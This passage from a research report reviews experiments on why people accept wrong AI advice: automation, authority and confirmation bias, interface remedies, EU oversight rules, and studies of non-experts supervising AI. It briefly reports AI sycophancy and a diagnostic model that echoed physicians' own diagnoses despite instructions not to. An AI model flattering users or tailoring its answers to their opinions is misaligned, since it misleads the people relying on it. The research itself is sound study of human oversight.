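However, participants may not believe the stated figure. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's reliability, and the Dutch participants may have doubted the 95%. Researchers should therefore ask people how often they expect each source to be right. If someone reads that the AI is right 75% of the time but believes it is right 90% of the time, that belief is itself evidence of authority bias.

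Letting people discover a source's accuracy for themselves is less dependable. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, trainee doctors did not accept more wrong suggestions after a series of correct ones. A run of correct answers, like the one that began Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, may therefore not always increase trust.

#### Evidence on screen or one click away

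One version of the experiment puts contrary evidence on screen, so people can see it even if they would not have looked for it. Another version makes them click a button to open it, and some will not. Comparing acceptance in the two versions shows how much it depends on people seeking evidence for themselves.

Clicking to open the evidence takes a little effort, so some people will skip it even when the advice comes from a peer. If moving the evidence behind a click has a larger effect when the advice comes from a machine, that indicates automation bias. Researchers also need to tell participants whether the adviser has seen the evidence, because someone who assumes that the AI has already read the document has a better reason not to open it than someone who knows it has not.

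Researchers can use logs of what people opened, when and for how long to tell whether participants decided before looking, or looked and accepted the advice anyway. Manzey and colleagues showed that people can open information without taking it in, so researchers should also ask participants a short question about the document afterwards.

Comparing people who opened the evidence with people who did not is a poor way to measure the benefit of checking, because those who already doubted the advice were probably more likely to open the evidence and would have rejected the advice more often anyway. Randomly deciding who has the evidence on screen avoids this problem.

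### Belief and motive

Experiments that vary the source and the access to evidence do not explain why people favour advice that agrees with them. A common explanation is that they want their view to be true. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand warn that standard experiments on political reasoning often cannot establish this, because prior belief and motive are easily confounded.

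For example, a supporter of the death penalty may want it to deter murder and may also believe that it does, perhaps because of what she has read. If she finds fault with a study that reports no deterrence, either the wish or the belief could be the reason. Comparing her with an opponent doesn't show which, because the opponent differs in both. The distinction matters because a well-founded belief, unlike a wish, can justify doubting the study.

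The Dutch surname experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Participants who followed the low score more often for El Amrani may have held a false belief about teachers of Moroccan background or been hostile to them. The outcome is discriminatory in both cases, but accurate information might correct a false belief and would probably do little to reduce hostility.

To separate motive from belief, researchers have to change one while keeping the other the same. They could take people with no opinion on whether a company's profits will rise and promise half of them a bonus if profits rise and the other half a bonus if they fall. The bonus is no evidence about profits, so any difference in how the two groups judge the same AI forecast must come from motive. To change belief instead, researchers could offer everyone the same bonus for a correct answer and randomly assign each person a short briefing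 that favours one side.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask people a yes-or-no question and give them wrong advice, which a document contradicts. They randomly assign the source of the advice (a peer, an expert or an AI) and whether the document is on screen or one click away. The wording of the advice stays the same, and every participant reads that the source is right 75% of the time and has not seen the document. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many people accept the wrong advice.

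| Source | Document on screen | Document one click away | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Expert | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| AI | 55% | 80% | 25 points |

The authority effect appears in the column where the document is on screen. People accept the same wrong advice 15 points more often from an expert or an AI than from a peer, although they know all three are equally accurate. They accept it no more often from the AI than from the expert.

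The loss of checking can be measured by how much acceptance rises when the document is moved behind a click. Acceptance rises by 10 points for both human sources, which is the effect of the added effort alone. It rises by 25 points for the AI, so the additional loss of checking with AI accounts for 15 points. The 80% in the bottom row therefore consists of 40 points that occur even with a peer's advice and the document in view, 15 for standing, 10 for the click and 15 for the additional loss of checking.

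An experiment like that of Qazi and colleagues would produce only the figures in the bottom row. One like the Dutch studies would compare 55% with 55% and find no difference between the AI and the expert, even though the AI does much more damage once the document is out of sight.

Not all of the first 40 points are due to the advice, because some people would choose the wrong answer even without it. A group given no advice would show how many. The experiment also needs questions on which the advice is right. Otherwise, a change that made people reject all advice would look like an improvement.

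Logs of who opens the document could be used to test whether less checking explains the additional 15 points. Suppose that people who open the document accept the advice as often as people who have the document on screen, and that people who leave it closed accept the advice 90% of the time. The figures in the table would then imply that 71% of people with the expert's advice open the document, compared with 29% of those with the AI's. If about 71% opened it in both groups, something else would have to explain the 15 points, such as people reading the document less carefully when an AI had already answered.

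#### Congruent and incongruent advice

To add prior belief to the example, suppose the researchers randomly assign each participant a briefing, read before the advice, that favours either the wrong answer or the right one. The wrong advice is then congruent with the briefing for half of the participants and incongruent for the other half. When the advice comes from the AI and the document is on screen, 70% of the congruent group and 40% of the incongruent group might accept the wrong advice, which averages to the 55% in the table.

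The briefing is evidence that people should take into account, so that gap of 30 points does not measure confirmation bias. But the briefing should not change how they weigh the document or the AI's answer. If participants report probabilities instead of only accepting or rejecting the advice, researchers can use odds to test whether it does.

Suppose that after the briefing, one group gives the wrong answer B a probability of 60% and the other gives it 40%. Their odds on B are 1.5 and 0.67, which differ by a factor of 2.25. Both groups then see the same AI answer and document. If they weigh these correctly, they multiply their odds by the same number, so their final odds should still differ by a factor of 2.25. If the AI is right 85% of the time and the document favours A by 20 to 1, as in the first example in this report, the two groups should end up giving B probabilities of about 30%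 and 16%.

If the first group instead ends up at 50% and the second at 16%, their odds differ by a factor of more than 5. People who leaned towards B have discounted the document, trusted the AI more because it agreed with them, or overweighted the briefing. Repeating the test without the AI's answer would show whether the extra trust in the AI caused the difference.

Prior belief can also affect whether people open the document when it is one click away. If 20% opened it after AI advice that agreed with their prior belief and 38% after advice that disagreed, the average would still be 29%, but some of the apparent automation bias would depend on the advice agreeing with what people already believed. Part of this difference would be sensible, because advice that disagrees with a person's prior belief is more likely to be wrong and therefore more worth checking.

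These comparisons need large samples. If each person answers one question, researchers would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference between the expert and the peer with the document on screen. The additional loss of checking with AI is also 15 points, but it combines four percentages, each with its own random error, so detecting it would take about 310 people in each of four groups. Filling all six cells of the table at that size would take about 1,850 people, and testing whether prior belief changes the loss of checking would take several times as many. In the second Dutch study, 792 people divided among four groups were too few to show whether the stereotype mattered more with one source than with the other, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge.

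## Interface designs that reduce unwarranted acceptance

Knowing why people accept wrong answers helps designers choose a remedy. Showing a document on screen will help someone who would never have opened it, but not someone who reads it and still trusts the AI too much. An interface can make people think before they accept an answer, make the answer easier to check, give people a better idea of how reliable it is, or keep their own opinions from influencing the answer.

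Any of these changes could also lead people to reject right answers. Suppose that an AI is right with probability *r*, and that a remedy makes correct decisions more common by *g* when the AI is wrong and less common by *l* when it is right. Accuracy then improves overall only if

$$(1-r)\,g > r\,l$$

If an AI is right 75% of the time, a gain of 18 percentage points on wrong advice outweighs a loss of less than 6 points on right advice. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same gain outweighs only a loss of less than about 1 point. A remedy that works well with a mediocre AI may therefore do harm with a good one, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

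### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts people before they can accept an answer. It should mainly reduce automation bias, because people who have already thought about a question have something to compare the answer with.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion and could then change their answer. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The table shows how often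 people identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing functions reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. People still did much worse on the questions where the AI was wrong than they would have done without it. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show whether deciding first works better than a delay.

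Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1, which implies that the forcing functions lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. This estimate is rough, and the loss could be due to chance. If the loss is real, the same forcing functions would make people less accurate overall with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

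Participants rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not find the task harder. They trusted and liked these systems slightly less, although neither difference was reliable. People who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to whether a design protects people from errors.

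Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The functions were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. People may not use a compulsory pause to think.

What people do during the pause may therefore matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some had to do both, and some did neither.

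Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the what-if question brought no clear benefit and may have done harm, yet participants considered that question more helpful. Looking for assumptions may have worked better because an assumption is easy to compare with the original request. For example, if a user wants a report for engineers and the plan assumes that the readers are customers, naming the assumption exposes the mistake, while imagining a different third step might not.

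#### Whose opinion comes first

Deciding first may bring little benefit to people who are less accurate than the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared deciding before seeing an AI's analysis with deciding after. In the trial, 70 American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on each diagnosis. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted their answers into the system, read its analysis and decided whether to revise them.

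Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. Seeing the AI first therefore gave a final score 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

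Physicians who saw the AI first were also slightly quicker, taking 631 seconds per case compared with 688. The difference was reliable only after Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. About 95% of both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, although people who volunteer for a study of AI probably like it more than most people do.

The AI alone averaged 87%. When an AI is that much more accurate than a physician's first answer, moving towards its opinion will usually help, whatever the reason. Deciding first did not clearly improve overall accuracy over seeing the AI's answer immediately, either in this trial or in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

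Physicians did not always benefit from changing their answers. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physicians read the AI's analysis. All 14 of these physicians who asked the AI nothing further still changed part of their answers. Everett and colleagues did not insert errors into the AI's analyses, so the trial does not show whether deciding first would have protected physicians from wrong advice.

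The trial suggests that how people use an AI's opinion matters. It used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial in which access to ordinary GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores. The structured comparison of opinions may explain why physicians gained more this time. But they were also more familiar with generative AI, as 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

### Making answers easier to check

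Forcing functions make people spend more time on an answer, whereas a good explanation makes the answer quicker to check. Explanations should therefore reduce automation bias, but they can also make the AI seem more reliable than it is.

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a wrong answer wastes 10 minutes, and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking then saves an average of 1.6 minutes per answer (0.2 × 0.8 × 10), not counting the time the check takes. A check isn't worthwhile if the reader has to spend three minutes working out the answer independently, but it is if an explanation lets them check in 30 seconds. However, if the explanation is so impressive that the reader thinks the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, a check will seem to save only 24 seconds, and the reader will skip it.

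Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested how effort affects overreliance on AI in five studies with 731 participants. As *AI Watchdog* reports, they found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task independently. For example, if an AI highlights its route through a maze, a user can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. Following a paragraph that describes every turn may take as long as solving the maze.

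An explanation also needs to reveal the kind of mistake the AI has made. In the experiment with photographs of meals, the simulated AI made mistakes by overlooking the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful participant could have noticed that one was missing. But much of the explanation gave figures about the suggested replacements, which didn't help anyone find the mistake. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw the explanation from the start identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Every suggestion came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

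Showing more of the AI's work can help if people are able to check it. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which showing partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, and showing complete solutions reduced it further. It also cites a study in which users became better at checking and correcting an AI's data analysis when the system divided the work into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit.

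An AI's answer may be easier to check when its steps refer to outside evidence than when it shows only its reasoning. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' responses to two AI systems, one that showed how it had used external tools and one that showed only its reasoning. With both systems, physicians trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones, but both problems were worse with the system that did not use tools. The study inferred reliance from physicians' rankings of the outputs, which are weaker evidence than their decisions about patients would be.

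*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. Some explanations make a mistake obvious while others only make the answer sound better, so an average across all of them is of limited use to a designer.

Even an explanation that makes checking easy may help users catch only one kind of error. Links from a contract summary to the relevant clauses let users check each claim in seconds, but do not help them notice a clause that the summary left out.

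### Correcting the credit people give the AI

Accuracy figures, confidence signals and warnings should reduce authority bias by giving people a more realistic view of the AI. They may also reduce automation bias if they remind people to check its answers. An overall accuracy figure helps readers judge how much to trust the AI in general, and signals attached to particular answers can also help them decide which ones to doubt.

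#### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy that combined these two kinds of information. It followed the team's trial in which flawed GPT-4o recommendations misled trained physicians. The researchers asked 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation they could consult. Three of the six recommendations contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted.

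The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial explains how the light worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

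- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange meant that the average was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that it was 100%, although a standard safety warning stayed on screen.

Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the accuracy figure and lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who scored the physicians did not know which group each was in. This is good evidence that the combination helped, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

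The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations. If all of it came from the flawed ones, physicians gained about 15 points on those cases. A gain of 20 points on the flawed recommendations and a loss of about 5 on the sound ones would produce almost the same average.

Physicians may have done better because the lights gave them new evidence, in effect a second opinion from three models, rather than because they became less biased. More evidence would help even someone who weighed everything correctly. Physicians could have followed the lights as uncritically as others followed the recommendations. A trial could test this by showing a green light with some wrong recommendations.

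The accuracy figure may have contributed nothing or made things worse. Half of the recommendations were flawed, so a high score on standard tests would have overstated their reliability. The trial tested the figure and the lights together, so their effects can't be separated.

The lights may also work less well outside the trial. Other models may detect deliberately inserted errors more easily than a model's natural mistakes. If GPT-5.1 makes a mistake, it may also rate that mistake highly, and models trained on similar text may do the same.

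Errors should also be less common in practice than in the trial, which would make the lights harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, 80% of red lights will mark a wrong one. If only 10% are wrong, about 31% will. Physicians who see mostly false alarms might learn to ignore the alarms, as the emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen may have done.

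#### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

A general warning is much simpler to provide. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants judged from tissue images whether a patient had a fictitious disease, which depended on whether most of the cells were dark or light. They practised first and had to show that they understood the rule.

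A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 images. It was wrong on 10 of them, all with the same narrow majority of dark or light cells. Participants then classified another 25 images without the AI, which showed whether they would repeat its mistakes.

In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second experiment (198 people) and the third (243 people), some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included a group that never had the AI's help. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of image on which the AI was wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the AI that made opposite errors.

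| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | None | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | No AI at any time | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who read a warning about the AI's errors followed its wrong advice roughly half as often as people who did not. Both groups made about the same number of mistakes on the remaining images, so there was no sign that the warning made people reject correct advice. Reading the warning took only a few seconds.

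Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. But the difference between the group told the AI was "20% wrong" and the group told it was "80% correct" could easily be due to chance. The only reliable difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the period with the AI.

The third experiment was less encouraging. While the AI was available, people with and without the warning made almost the same number of mistakes, and both groups did far worse than people without AI. After the AI was removed, people who had used it with the warning no longer differed reliably from people who had never used AI, whereas people who had used it without the warning still did. However, the two AI groups did not differ reliably from each other, so this is only weak evidence that the warning prevented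 a lasting effect.

It is also unclear whether warnings work by correcting people's trust. In the first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy later gave the most accurate estimate of how often it was wrong (22%, compared with the true figure of 17%), yet they had followed its wrong advice most often. The warning may have helped mainly by making people look more carefully at the images, which would make it a remedy for automation bias more than for authority bias.

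Looking carefully was enough in these experiments because the images were easy to classify. On a harder task, a warning may create doubt without helping people find the right answer. Warnings can also mislead people. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

### Countering confirmation bias

A warning that the AI makes mistakes will not help much if people apply it only to unwelcome answers. To counter confirmation bias, an interface can make questions more neutral, show opposing evidence or use a model that is less likely to agree with the user.

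Leung and Urminsky's experiments suggest that giving broader answers to people's own questions works better than asking them to word their questions neutrally. A chatbot asked "Why does gluten make me so tired?" could begin its answer with the common causes of tiredness. This should help people who start with a wrong belief, but it could also weaken a correct one.

Rewording a question is not enough if the model already has the user's opinion. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's instructions were to disregard the physician's opinion in its own analysis. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of cases where it had received them first, compared with 3% where it had not. Such agreement is weaker support for the physician's diagnoses than it appears to be. A more reliable design would have the AI complete its analysis before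 it receives the physician's opinion.

People often mix facts and opinions in ordinary chats, which makes the two harder to separate. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six LLMs with simulated patients whose biases affected what they told the model. This made the diagnoses much less accurate, especially those from less capable models. Changing the instructions helped little, but combining a conversational model with a second model for reasoning restored most of the lost accuracy. Because the patients were simulated, the study does not show whether real patients would accept a correct diagnosis that contradicted what they already believed.

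#### Opposing arguments and agreeable models

A chatbot can counter confirmation bias by raising opposing arguments, and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments suggest that a few are enough. This may lower user satisfaction, as it did with Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot. Giving facts on both sides in a warm tone might reduce this effect, since people's enjoyment in the sycophancy experiments came mainly from validation rather than one-sided facts.

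A chatbot's disagreement is useful only if it depends on the evidence. A chatbot that always disagrees with its users gives them no more information about who is right than one that always agrees. Constant disagreement would help users who are wrong, but it would also give users who are right a reason to change their answer. Presenting arguments for both answers avoids favouring either one in advance, but the reader still has to judge which argument is better.

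In *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), the behavioural research organisation BIT reports its experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Help from an LLM made some people reconsider an intuitive but mistaken choice. In one scenario about choosing a meeting room, showing people an LLM reduced the sunk cost effect, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. BIT warns, however, that an LLM can also supply a plausible-sounding reason for a bad choice. The experiment did not test confirmation bias, but the warning applies to it too.

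### The EU's requirement for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Vicente and Matute summarise it, these people must be able to understand the system's strengths and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

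An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed this duty, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duty covers systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, so it would not usually apply to someone asking a general-purpose chatbot why they are tired.

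People can know about automation bias and still show it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had read a warning followed wrong advice almost as often as those who had not. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which participants followed the AI's mistakes even though they knew that its advice could be wrong and that they could overrule it. According to NEJM Clinician, flawed GPT-4o recommendations misled physicians even after a 20-hour course on AI. That trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the problem.

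Besides awareness, Article 14 requires that people can understand and override the system. But Vicente and Matute, citing legal scholars, point out that current laws do not define adequate supervision or specify how to ensure that it is meaningful. A developer might add a warning and an override button but leave overseers too little time or evidence to use them. A more demanding test would give overseers a realistic workload that included known errors, then measure how many errors they caught and how many correct answers they rejected.

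## Measuring how well people and AI systems decide together

A person who catches some of an AI's errors can still make the final decisions worse by rejecting too many of its right answers. To detect this, researchers have to compare the joint decisions of the person and the AI with the decisions each would have made alone.

### The person alone, the AI alone and the deference baseline

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. Two of the tasks had very different results:

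| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. With the hotel reviews, people using the AI did better than people alone, but they would have done better still by accepting everything the AI told them. Comparing only people with and without the AI would make the reviews look like the greater success, because the gain was 14 percentage points for the reviews and 9 for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

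The deference baseline is the accuracy a person would reach by accepting every AI answer. If everyone sees the same fixed answers, this is the AI's accuracy on those questions. With a chatbot the two can differ, because the answer depends on what the user asks. In the trial where access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnoses, the researchers would have had to score the answers each physician actually received to tell whether physicians rejected good advice or never got it.

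Legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes prevent people from leaving a decision to the AI. Whether to use the AI then depends mainly on whether people decide better with it than alone, but the deference baseline still shows how much of its help they are failing to use.

### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. People working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

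The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). It also did worse than the better of the two when people chose between set options (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better, but the gain could be due to chance (*g* = 0.19).

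Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. A preprint by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. The pattern is the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This shortfall is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so there is no good evidence that people have become worse at working with AI.

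Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis include a score for the AI alone, so the other nine-tenths can't show whether people would have done better by deferring to the AI. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. In both analyses, smaller studies seemed to report larger gains over people alone, so the true gains may be smaller than 0.53 and 0.64.

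The two analyses have different results on explanations. In the earlier one, explanations from the AI made no detectable difference. In the newer one, they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this association as exploratory, because experiments that include explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

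An overall score does not show why a person with an AI falls short of the AI alone. Two rates help to explain it, and both require a record of the person's first answer:

- The adoption rate is how often people move to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice is right.
- The resistance rate is how often people keep a right first answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

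In an invented case, a person makes 200 yes-or-no decisions. The person alone is right on 140 and the AI on 170.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer right | 122 | 18 |
| Person's first answer wrong | 48 | 12 |

The person adopts right advice in 36 of 48 cases (75%) and resists wrong advice in 6 of 18 (33%). If they also keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, they are right on 122 + 36 + 6 = 164 of 200 decisions (82%). This is better than the 70% they would have scored alone but worse than the 85% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Always siding with whichever of the two was right would have produced 188 correct decisions, but nobody could do this without knowing the answers.

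Compared with accepting everything, the person gained 6 right decisions by resisting wrong advice and lost 12 by ignoring right advice. Writing *a* for the adoption rate and *b* for the resistance rate, the difference from the AI's score is

$$18b - 48(1-a)$$

With *a* at 75%, the person would have to resist wrong advice 12 times out of 18 to match the AI. Even with the lower score, the person is worth keeping if each AI error they catch would have done more than twice as much harm as each error they introduce.

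The two rates also show how well the person can tell good advice from bad, but only when read together, since a person who accepts everything has a perfect adoption rate. This person switched to the AI's answer in 75% of the disagreements where it was right and 67% of those where it was wrong, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. Someone who followed the AI in 48 of the 66 disagreements, chosen at random, would get about 162 decisions right on average, only two fewer than this person. When people follow advice at random, their two rates add up to 100% on average, whatever share of it they follow. Here they add up to 108%, which is the 75% of right answers the person adopted plus the 33% of wrong answers they rejected.

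Neither rate includes the 12 decisions on which the person and the AI made the same mistake. These are a third of the 36 remaining errors, and choosing better between the two answers would not remove them. The person would have to check other evidence to catch them, even when the AI agreed. Sycophancy adds to these shared errors without necessarily changing either rate.

#### Ear infections in Sweden

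Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, collected the data needed to calculate both rates. They showed 21 pictures of children's eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind it, then saw the pictures again with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for 18 of the 21 pictures (86%), but participants did not know this.

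Hedman and colleagues report that accuracy improved from 64% to 75%. However, accepting every suggestion would have raised it to 86%, and even the most experienced physicians reached only 80%.

Participants switched to the right answer in 784 of the 1,530 cases where they were initially wrong and the suggestion was right (51%). They kept a right answer against a wrong suggestion in 148 of 322 cases (46%). The 51% figure is uncertain because the published counts give a final accuracy of 70% instead of the reported 75%, and the mismatch lies in the cases where the suggestion was right. The true figure could be as high as about two-thirds.

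Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. According to the published count, participants ended up wrong in 284 of the 3,132 cases where both their first answer and the suggestion were right. The same counting problem may explain part of this, but people also don't always classify a difficult picture the same way twice. A group that saw the pictures twice without any suggestions would have shown how often that happens.

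Participants and the AI often made errors on the same pictures. The three pictures with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, and participants had already misclassified them 59% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that this difficulty made the wrong suggestions harder to spot.

They also calculated an "automation bias" score by dividing the number of right answers that participants gave up after a wrong suggestion by the number they kept. The score was 1.2 overall and 0.9 for the most experienced physicians. Because 0.9 is below 1, they concluded that wrong suggestions did not mislead this group. But at 0.9, these physicians gave up 47% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and their accuracy on the pictures with wrong suggestions fell from 56% to 36%.

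### Non-experts supervising an AI

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. They asked whether simple procedures would help people score above the 75% they could have achieved by deferring to the AI.

#### Arguments for both answers

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half read an argument for each of the two answers.

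Recchia and colleagues cite 75% as GPT-4's accuracy on these questions, and GPT-4 wrote the opposing arguments. But participants questioned a chatbot that used an older model, GPT-3.5. For each participant, the answers the researchers had recorded from the model beforehand were right on three of the four questions.

People's first answers were right 55% of the time, and their final answers 71%. The conversations therefore helped, but people still did reliably worse than the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's recorded answers. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy implies they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 it got right.

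Reading both arguments did not reliably improve overall accuracy (73% against 69%). It did help people when the model was wrong, although this result comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions was about 16 points higher.

The change in participants' probabilities suggests why. People who had read both arguments raised their odds on the model's answer by a factor of about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5 for people who had not. An answer from a source that is right 75% of the time justifies a factor of 3. The comparison is rough because participants did not know the exact figure and the conversations gave them other evidence. However, people who read the arguments scored worse on a standard measure of how accurate their probabilities were, apparently because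 the other group had more confidence in the model and the model was usually right.

In 40 of the 72 successes, participants investigated well, by drawing contradictions out of the chatbot, piecing together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation, despite giving a wrong one earlier. The rest included slips, one person who already knew the answer and six people who had learned nothing useful.

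#### Twenty minutes of research

In the second study, people had more time and access to outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, before deciding. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

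The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly but reliably worse. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so participants may have wasted time on the rest.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. The group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but its scores varied widely. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI, while two others scored 50% and 58%. In the group that saw GPT-4's answers without the list, scores had a standard deviation of only four points and averaged close to GPT-4's own score, as one would expect if most people had accepted most of its answers. The AI may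 have helped the weakest participants while holding back the strongest.

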